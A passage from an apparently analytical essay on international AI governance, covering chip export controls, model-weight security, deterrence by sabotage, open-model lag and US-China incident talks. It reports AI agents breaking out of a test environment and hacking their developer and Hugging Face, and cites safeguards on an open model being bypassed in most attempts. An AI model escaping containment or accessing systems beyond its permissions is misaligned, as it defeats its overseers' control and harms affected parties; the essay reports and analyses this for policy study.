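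American officials also have stronger powers than the Accord suggests. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine top models for up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Yet the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market that same month, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. The government was already deciding which models people could use, even though it says it opposes robust regulation. This fits Barnett and Scher's 2025 prediction that governments would abandon light regulation as AI became important to their armies and economies.

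These interventions are good evidence that a state can act quickly, but weaker evidence that it is accountable. In early November the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Voters and foreign governments cannot easily judge a system whose rules they have not seen. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Slovak think tank on Asia, thinks that confusing and fast-changing American policy might even make China look like the more predictable partner.

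National control works best when the government responsible for a company also answers to the people the company might harm. The United States can investigate OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face and punish it under American law. Australia has less power over OpenAI, even though one of the company's agents got into an Australian government database. Australia could fine OpenAI or exclude it from the Australian market, but it would need an agreement with the United States to have any say in how OpenAI tests its agents in California.

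Supporters of state control reply that such an agreement can be small. Two governments can agree to report incidents to each other without giving an international agency any powers, and the United States and China reached a narrow deal of this kind in September. A small agreement is quicker to write and easier to abandon if the other side cheats. But nearly 200 countries use AI from a few suppliers, and two-party deals would leave some of them uncovered, mostly those with little to offer in return.

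### China's position and its new organisation

Like the United States, China emphasises sovereignty and dislikes outside interference. But it supports international organisation, and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes it as not opposed to oversight of AI within the UN framework. Trump's claim that China also wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" does not fit what Chinese diplomats were saying that week.

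At the Security Council on 23 September, China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI and called for a global framework with broad consensus, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He wanted governments to improve regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, to act against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI, and to make sure that humans keep the final decision over its military use.

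Much of the speech was about access. Fu said that every country had the right to choose its own AI technology, products and services, and that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides, and encouraged open-source development. On 24 November he told the Council that states must protect every country's right to use technology for peaceful purposes and avoid "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

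This resembles the NPT's right to peaceful nuclear energy, but Fu's statements include no offer to admit inspectors in return. The statements are also aimed at American policy. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* links China's emphasis on openness to tighter US export controls on chips and model weights, which China presents as an attempt to keep technological dominance. Chinese officials might see a non-proliferation body that restricted chips as the same controls under an international name.

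WAICO puts the emphasis on access into practice. At its launch, Xi Jinping called it an answer to the call of the Global South (mostly developing countries), according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres said at the same event that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". The founding agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

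Its structure is simple. A Council of members makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists its priorities:

- training people and widening access to AI, especially in developing countries;
- matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and building open-source systems together;
- supporting the UN's work on AI and development.

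None of these requires a member to declare its chips, report a training run or let anyone test a model. But the agreement aims to reduce risks and promote safe AI, and the Council can create subsidiary bodies, so WAICO could take on safety work later. Its members could also agree to add inspectors, but an organisation that countries join to get technology would have trouble persuading them to accept restrictions on that technology.

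The organisation has grown slowly since the ceremony in July. In August it had 37 members, including Brazil, South Africa, Iran, Serbia and Kenya. By November it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026). Its foreign ministry promised to keep working to get the organisation running and to focus on practical cooperation with developing countries. Kenya and South Africa also signed the Call for Control, so at least some members want both Chinese help and an institution that deals with dangerous AI.

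Experts disagree about whether WAICO matters. Caster sees it as a way to spread China's model of state control over information. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) points out that "human control" of AI, a phrase Chinese leaders use often, in practice means control by Communist Party bodies. Blablová thinks WAICO is so far mostly a new label for help that China already gives to individual countries, and she expects Chinese standards to spread more through the use of Chinese models than through documents. She also thinks WAICO could improve safety by encouraging better testing. Studies have found that prompts can bypass the restrictions on some leading Chinese models more easily than those on comparable Western ones.

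China's support for open models is the biggest obstacle to its joining a non-proliferation scheme. Just before the Shanghai conference, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that ranked in the top three on one index of model performance. Alibaba's open Qwen models have been downloaded nearly a billion times. Chatham House argues that this popularity helps China's bid to write the rules, because countries that rely on Chinese models have a reason to listen to China's government. Restricting the weights would reduce that influence.

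Even so, China's support for openness has limits. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models' weights. In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). So the Chinese government is preparing to decide for itself what leaves the country, much as the American government does. That might eventually make a shared list of dangerous exports possible, but each government would still want to write its own list.

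### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

If states keep control of AI, they need a way to stop a rival from using it to dominate everyone else. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes deterrence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the AI data company Scale AI at the time. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

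If one country appeared close to building a superintelligence that would give it lasting power over the others, its rivals would see this as a threat to their survival. They would begin by spying on the project. They could then sabotage it covertly, for instance through an insider who corrupts a training run, or launch cyberattacks on its data centres or power supply. If that failed, they could bomb the data centres. Since every great power can foresee this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed, so each has a reason not to try. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the AI powers are already in this situation, because large AI projects are fairly easy to damage.

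Deterrence between great powers would do little about terrorists, who have no data centres to threaten. The strategy relies instead on non-proliferation to stop them, which each government would carry out on its own territory. Governments would track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft, and require safeguards that stop models from helping with weapons. These measures cover much of what an AI agency might do, but no international inspector would check them. The strategy also urges states to stay competitive, for example by making chips at home.

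The threat of sabotage only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. A country with nuclear missiles hidden in submarines can retaliate after an enemy attacks, so it has little reason to strike early. But sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, which gives a government a reason to act on incomplete information rather than risk waiting too long.

Barnett and Scher doubt that such an arrangement would be stable. It depends on states being able to see and damage each other's projects, which is probably fairly easy while frontier training needs many thousands of chips in large buildings, but that could change. Each project must also guard its weights well enough to keep out criminals and terrorists while still letting foreign governments watch and sabotage it. A company that protected itself fully against Chinese or American spies, as many security experts would advise, would weaken the deterrent.

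An invented example shows how sensitive deterrence is to these conditions. A state is deciding whether to race for superintelligence. It gains 100 if it wins and loses 50 if a rival stops it, and staying out is worth nothing. Let *q* be the chance that the rival both notices the project and manages to stop it. Racing is then worth

100 × (1 − *q*) − 50 × *q*,

which falls below zero when *q* is more than two-thirds. If the rival has a 90% chance of noticing and its sabotage works 80% of the time, *q* is 0.72. Racing has an expected loss of 8, so the state stays out. If the state hides the project well enough to cut the chance of notice to 70%, *q* falls to 0.56 and racing has an expected gain of 16.

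The rival also has to decide whether to attack. Suppose it would suffer 100 units of harm if the first state achieved dominance, while an attack would bring 20 units of harm from retaliation and have an 80% chance of stopping the project. If *p* is the chance that a suspicious project really is a bid for dominance, an attack is worthwhile when 80 × *p* is more than 20, which means *p* is above 25%. The rival would therefore attack even some projects that were probably innocent. If retaliation would do 90 units of harm instead, the rival would never attack, and the first state could ignore the threat. Weaker retaliation therefore makes the rival's threat more believable but also makes mistaken attacks more likely.

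Barnett and Scher therefore rate the risk of war under this approach as high. But they think it would slow AI development, needs little cooperation, and carries less risk of losing control than light regulation does. They also wrote that thinking about the approach was at an early stage.

Hendrycks and his co-authors anticipated part of this criticism. They suggest that states explain in advance which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and use inspections, possibly carried out by AI, to show that a project is harmless. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), which defends deterrence as better than the alternatives. They argue, as MIRI does for its draft treaty, that a frightened government might attack anyway, so clear limits are safer than guesswork.

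This is a reasonable reply to the charge that the strategy creates the danger of war, but a less convincing reason to do without international institutions. States would need to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance, and they would need evidence good enough to justify calling off an attack. In the example, the rival holds back only if something lowers its suspicion to 25% or less, and assurances from a government accused of racing for superintelligence are unlikely to do that. The government would have to admit either the rival's officials or inspectors both sides trusted to check.

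## Can dangerous AI be kept from spreading?

MIRI's ban, Belfield's chip agreement and the deterrence strategy of Hendrycks and his co-authors all assume that governments can keep others from getting at least some dangerous AI. That assumption has held up fairly well for nuclear weapons, mainly because highly enriched uranium and plutonium are very hard to get. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which treat advanced chips as the counterpart of nuclear material. Hatz thinks the comparison is useful even where it doesn't hold, because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

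### Uranium compared with chips, weights and algorithms

Uranium ore is fairly common, but less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a bomb's chain reaction, and few countries can raise that share to the roughly 90% that weapons designers want. Advanced chips are scarce for a similar reason, since silicon is cheap but only a few companies can turn it into an AI chip. By contrast, a developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars producing a set of model weights, but each further copy costs almost nothing, and any number of people can use the same algorithm.

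Uranium and chips are both physical goods that customs officers can find. But a chip's owner can rent it over the internet to someone on another continent, whereas a government that pays a foreign plant to enrich uranium still has to bring the uranium home. A model's weights cross borders even more easily. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they would fit on a portable drive and take about 43 minutes to send over a one-gigabit connection. The kind of accounting that IAEA safeguards rely on would not reveal the theft of weights, because a thief who copies them leaves the originals in place.

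Enriching uranium leaves microscopic particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth swab. AI chips leave no such trace, although the power use of a large data centre makes big training runs at least partly detectable. Research is much harder to detect because many new methods need very few chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) knows of no reliable way to find every cluster on which someone could develop such methods.

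A country starting from scratch usually needs years to build an enrichment plant and make enough uranium for a bomb, which gives other governments time to respond. Building an advanced chip industry takes at least as long. But someone who already has the chips can train a model in weeks or months, or run an existing one the same day if they also have its weights.

The comparison between AI chips and nuclear material gets weaker with time. A bomb physically requires a minimum amount of enriched uranium or plutonium, however much a country's physicists know. But the computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, so a country with too few chips for a dangerous model today may have enough in a few years without acquiring any more.

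### Cutting off chips

Chipmaking is concentrated at every stage, and Belfield's chip agreement relies on this concentration. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and Japanese and American companies make much of the other specialised equipment. Chip designers depend on software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. A handful of companies, such as TSMC, Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC, own the factories that make cutting-edge chips. Scher suggests that the software companies and factories could help enforce an agreement, because they can see who is designing a chip and how powerful it will be.

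Restricting chipmaking machines should have the most lasting effect, since a country without them cannot easily make replacement chips. The United States cannot do this alone. Bills in the US Senate would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

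The US government already bans sales of the country's most advanced AI chips to China, largely to keep its lead. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, loosened the rules for somewhat weaker chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that export licences would be denied with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or less advanced chips. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) cap shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped for use in the United States. The buyer must also screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

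BIS's tighter rules on renting computing power took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips for data centres that sell "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. They also need licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, though many buyers with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must check who owns or controls their customers.

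These controls have lagged behind their targets. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and US officials are investigating whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, ABC News reports. The rule on remote access came 17 months after Nvidia stopped those sales.

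Export controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but at least seven of them now release strong open-weight systems, according to *Red Lines* (2026), an American study of the security risks from Chinese AI. An international body could close some routes that a single country cannot, especially if the countries that host the data centres cooperated. It would still have to deal with China's own chip production.

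### Protecting model weights

Companies keep closed weights on their own servers and let customers use the model only through an app or programming interface. This keeps the model from spreading unless somebody steals the weights. Scher worries mainly about AI that could carry out forbidden AI research, and he lists tighter security, rules on releasing weights and companies' own policies as ways to stop it from spreading. He thinks these measures could limit access, but that corporate security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state. Better security is therefore more useful against criminals than against such states.

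He would rather prevent such systems from being built at all. A treaty might, for example, limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research skill. But nobody can yet establish the limits of a model's abilities, so a low score would offer little reassurance. Another obstacle is that leading companies are trying to automate their own research.

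Governments have begun to treat models as controlled exports. A US rule of January 2025 restricted exports of the weights of closed models (Hogan Lovells, 2025). The Trump administration abandoned that rule within months, but its action against Anthropic in June 2026 also relied on export controls.

China's October export-control draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reports that the draft would restrict deploying models abroad if they contain controlled technology, but would not restrict access through programming interfaces. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run Global Times, reports that the draft would ban some exports outright, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence, key infrastructure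 or core government work. Although the list is a draft, exporters have had to register some transfers in advance since 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

The draft's exemption for technology that is already public is sensible, because a licensing office cannot recall files that people abroad have downloaded, but it means the controls do not cover the most widely available Chinese models. The bans that the Global Times describes also depend on what data a model was trained on or whom an agent serves, so they could miss a model that is very good at hacking. China's list therefore looks better suited to protecting state secrets than to stopping the spread of dangerous abilities, and its simplified licensing for open-source exports supports this reading.

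### Limiting what researchers publish

Nuclear secrecy has a mixed record. Before the atomic bomb existed, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep their fission research secret, with limited success at best. Soviet spies later got past the security of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the bomb. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who concluded that even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, key AI ideas would leak fast enough to keep rivals close behind. According to another study in the review, secrecy can also destroy the trust that governments need to cooperate.

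American law still treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone produces it. Scher cites this as a precedent for AI and suggests that officials could review work from high-risk organisations before publication, perhaps with automated tools. If leading developers neither published nor leaked their methods, he thinks outsiders could learn only from the open-source community, which might be several months behind the frontier. He expects this to delay a secret project at first, but not to give lasting assurance that it had stalled. An important trick may be simple enough for an employee to remember and take to a new job.

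Criminal penalties might achieve more. Scher guesses that making frontier research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. The need for large clusters would also offer some protection, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually have to test them at scale. Both constraints weaken as AI takes over the research, since a covert project with enough chips could run many copies of a model in place of human researchers who fear prison.

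### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models provide the best public evidence of how quickly abilities spread. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a broad index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier, and it will keep growing until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

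Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, as Raschka notes, so the gap between the best existing models and those anyone can download is probably larger. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private data. Open models may look better on public tests because their developers can prepare for them.

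Estimates of the lag in hacking are somewhat longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. But hacking skills may not always spread more slowly than general ability. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government testing centre CAISI, found that the model matched a closed model released six months earlier in general ability, but one released only four months earlier in cyber ability.

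In 2026, Anthropic gave defenders a head start of about five months by restricting access to a model that was good at hacking. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyber exploits on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and held back its weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then released them for anyone to use. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that the model was also strong at building exploits, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They write for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Barry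 also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models for cyber ability.

Running a large open model still takes expensive hardware, but this only delays access for some people. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

### Should developers release weights at all?

Supporters of open models point to people the big companies serve badly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa who use their phones to diagnose diseased cassava leaves without a signal. These models are useful partly because their users don't have to ask anyone's permission or send their data abroad. AISI adds that some safety research requires access to weights, and that providers can't change or withdraw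 a model that users have already downloaded.

Concentration of power is a more serious objection to a ban. If only a few companies could hold powerful models, everyone else would depend on those companies' prices and rules, and on the governments that regulate them. An international body that restricted access to model weights would protect today's leading companies from competition unless it also guaranteed others access. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

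Some defenders of open models also think the danger has been exaggerated. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month by then, with little visible damage. A wave of serious software vulnerabilities followed in October. Lambert largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it, and thinks "fine" might be the wrong word given the expensive changes the software industry would have to make. He also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. But that step has become cheap. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

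The main reply is that nobody can undo a release. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI warns that once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. If Lambert is right about one model, its release does little harm, but a developer that misjudged the next one could not correct the mistake. The benefits Mozilla describes mostly come from small or specialised models, so a rule that applied only above a capability threshold could preserve them. Such a rule would do less to address the worry about power, which concerns the strongest models.

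### How long denial could last

A Lawfare article calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to concentrate on cybersecurity. For hacking, this is largely right if developers keep publishing models at the current rate. A delay of four to seven months is still useful, because defenders can repair many flaws in that time. The same delay would help much less against biological weapons, because a society cannot develop and distribute a vaccine for every possible pathogen in half a year.

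But the present gap measures how soon some well-funded company chooses to publish a comparable model. Criminals didn't train GLM-5.3, and few could have. If every company able to train such a model kept its weights secure, other groups would need their own chips, and the delay would depend on how quickly better methods made up for the chips they lacked. Suppose a group has a fixed stock of chips that gives it 1/*k* of the computing power needed for a dangerous model, and that the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year. The group catches up after

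log *k* / log *r* years.

The table uses two rates discussed earlier. MIRI's treaty drafters assumed a threefold yearly fall, and a later MIRI analysis suggested a 60-fold fall for matching abilities someone else has already reached.

| Computing power the group has | Requirement falls threefold a year | Requirement falls 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of what it needs | 2.1 years | 7 months |
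| One-hundredth of what it needs | 4.2 years | 13 months |

These are illustrations, and they assume that the group learns of each new method as soon as it appears. Limits on research would lengthen the delay by slowing the discovery of methods and their spread. If the limits slowed the fall in necessary computing power to 1.5-fold a year, a group with a tenth of that power would have to wait almost six years.

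Large stocks of advanced chips are the easiest thing to contain, and can probably be kept for years from a country with no chip industry or a group with no state backing. Closed weights can be kept from criminals until security fails or someone publishes an equivalent model, which is currently a matter of months. Research secrets may last about as long, and published weights cannot be recalled. Dangerous AI could be kept from spreading for years only if the United States and China both prevented the publication of dangerous weights, and neither now requires its companies to withhold them. Even that would not satisfy MIRI, which fears the first superintelligence as much as copies of it.

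## Must states agree on the danger before they can trust one another?

The United States and China would each give up sales and influence by keeping dangerous model weights unpublished, so neither is likely to do it unless it expects the other to do the same. An agency that inspected both countries could give them that confidence, but governments won't admit inspectors from an agency they distrust. They might trust one if they agreed on the danger it was meant to prevent. To agree on that, they would need to know what each other's best systems can do and how often those systems go wrong, but governments that distrust each other keep that information secret.

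Supporters of the gradual approach would break this circle with evidence, since scientists can learn a good deal without access to anyone's secrets. Others would begin with small deals, or with inspection methods that require little trust. Some expect governments to do nothing until a disaster happens. A simple game makes these options easier to compare.

### A game between two states

Two states each decide whether to race towards more powerful AI or restrain themselves, without first seeing the other's decision. The table gives invented payoffs for one state, and the other state's payoffs are the same.

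| | The other state restrains | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state restrains | 4 | 0 |
| This state races | 5 if it sees no danger, 3 if it does | 2 |

A government that sees no danger values racing alone at 5, because it expects a lasting economic and military lead. It then does better by racing whatever the other state does. If the other state holds back, racing gets it 5 instead of 4, and if the other state races, it gets 2 instead of 0. If both governments think this way, both race and each gets 2, although each would have got 4 if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a government that was certain of its rival's restraint would still do better by racing.

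Now suppose the government comes to believe that it might lose control of what it builds. Racing alone is worth less to it, say 3. It would now rather restrain if the other state does, but it would still rather race than be the only one to hold back. Its choice depends on *p*, the probability it gives to the other state's restraint. Restraining is worth 4*p*, and racing is worth

3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*,

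so restraint is at least as good when *p* is 2/3 or more.

Verification lowers the confidence required. If inspectors caught a racing state early, the state that had held back could start catching up sooner and lose less. If early detection raised the restrained state's payoff from 0 to 1.5, restraint would be worth 1.5 + 2.5*p*, which equals the payoff from racing when *p* is 1/3. A government that sees the danger would therefore need only half as much confidence in its rival as it would without verification.

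Early detection of this kind won't persuade a government that sees no danger to hold back, because racing is still better for it at every value of *p*. But if detection also let the other state respond so quickly that racing alone was worth 3.5 instead of 5, even an unworried government would hold back once it thought its rival at least 50% likely to do the same. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles in 1972 on roughly this basis. Each could count the other's silos by satellite and build more if the other cheated, so neither had to share the other's view of the world. States can therefore reach an agreement without sharing a fear, provided they can detect cheating early and respond in time, but nobody can yet promise that they could do so for AI.

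Each government also needs to be confident that its rival sees the danger. Suppose one government thinks there is an 80% chance that its rival sees the danger, and an 80% chance that a rival who sees it would hold back. Multiplying these gives a *p* of 0.64, just under two-thirds, so it races. The rival may be making the same calculation, in which case both could race even though both want to stop. This is a good reason to publish findings jointly, since governments that read identical findings in separate secret intelligence reports would still not know what the other believed.

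The game leaves out other countries and treats each state as a single player, although companies make many of the decisions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026 while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Sam Altman also slowed development at OpenAI that month. Neither had any assurance from Chinese developers. They seem to have decided that racing was worth less than they had thought, though they were still just as unsure about their rivals.

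### Hiroshima did not produce a treaty for 23 years

After August 1945, no government needed a scientific panel to explain what an atomic bomb could do, but the first American plan for international control soon failed, partly because of a dispute over which steps should come first. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968, by which time five countries had tested nuclear weapons. Two of them, France and China, did not join until 1992.

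Governments learned from Hiroshima that the bomb was terrible and that a country that had it alone would be extremely powerful. The second lesson gave them more reason to race for it. Two weeks after the explosion, Stalin set up a special committee to speed up the Soviet bomb project.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had a more useful effect, because it frightened both leaders with the prospect of a war neither wanted. Within ten months their governments had agreed on a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The NPT took another five years.

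A demonstration of AI's power could therefore make agreement harder. If a government used AI to shut down a rival's electricity grid, others would probably conclude that they needed the same ability. An AI system that escaped its developer's control would give governments a better reason for restraint, since it would show each of them that its own AI might harm it.

### Ozone and climate

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer that blocks ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but did not require them to cut CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Under the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, industrialised countries agreed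 to halve their use of CFCs in about a decade.

Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the 1987 Montreal Protocol before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole. The negotiators dealt with the uncertainty by requiring regular scientific reviews, so that the limits could change with the evidence. In 1990, with stronger evidence, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely. This is the best precedent for acting before everyone agrees, because governments needed only to believe that the danger was plausible to set the first limits.

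But cutting CFCs was unusually cheap. A few companies made most of them, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. American officials estimated that the benefits, mainly fewer skin cancers, would far exceed the costs. A country that cut its CFCs alone would still have gained something, whereas a state that holds back alone in the AI game gets nothing.

Climate negotiators had a much harder problem and much better evidence as time went on. Nine years after the IPCC, the climate science panel, began work, governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets for rich countries. The United States never ratified it. Canada, on course to miss its target, announced its withdrawal in 2011 and faced no penalty. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target, and the committee that oversees compliance cannot punish anyone. The panel's evidence persuaded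 governments to negotiate but not to accept strong enforcement, because each country would pay the full cost of its own cuts and share the benefit with everyone else.

Like CFCs, AI has few leading producers, but restraint would be expensive, as it is with fossil fuels. Which comparison fits better depends heavily on the danger a government has in mind. A government that expected to lose control of its own superintelligence would have a selfish reason to stop, much as the United States had with CFCs. A government worried mostly about harm to people in other countries would be tempted to continue, as large emitters of carbon dioxide are. More evidence of misuse might therefore lead to years of reports and voluntary targets, while convincing evidence about loss of control could change policy faster.

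### The Hugging Face incident as a shared shock

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the closest thing so far to such evidence. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked OpenAI as well as Hugging Face. Because the developer was also a victim, the case is more like the Cuban missile crisis than the bombing of Hiroshima.

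Besides the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, Dylan Welch, an analyst at the German Marshall Fund, lists others involving Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Neither Chinese nor American officials can therefore blame the problem solely on the other country.

The incident also shows how information can become public without any government's permission. The agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, which had its own reasons to investigate and publish what it found. If they had stayed on OpenAI's servers, or had belonged to a military laboratory, the public might never have heard of them. Evidence that emerges this way is biased towards accidents with outside victims and provides very little information about secret state projects.

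The attack was a fairly mild shock, and critics of the UN's scientific panel could reasonably read it as a failure of corporate oversight. It also demonstrated the agents' hacking skills, which intelligence services in both countries might want for themselves. President Trump called fears of AI a hoax two months after the attack and, as Welch notes, wrote that whoever wins AI wins.

Even so, within a week of Trump's hoax remark, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two countries warn each other about AI incidents. The summer's events probably helped, but there were other pressures too, including public warnings from AI companies and the need for a state visit to produce results. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action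 together".

### What the two governments agreed in September

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but no second round followed. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Bessent made the new proposal to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. The talks left out controls on chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that this first dialogue took place within the two countries' regular trade consultations. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. Putting AI under the trade negotiators quickly gave it senior attention, but a tariff dispute could now interrupt talks about safety.

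Both governments announced the result after the leaders met in Washington. The American wording comes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both that wording and the version from China's State Council.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
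| Purpose | "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese accounts of the dialogue match closely except in what they call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the State Council kept calling it AI. The difference is harmless as long as both governments understand that the dialogue also covers ordinary AI systems.

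Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

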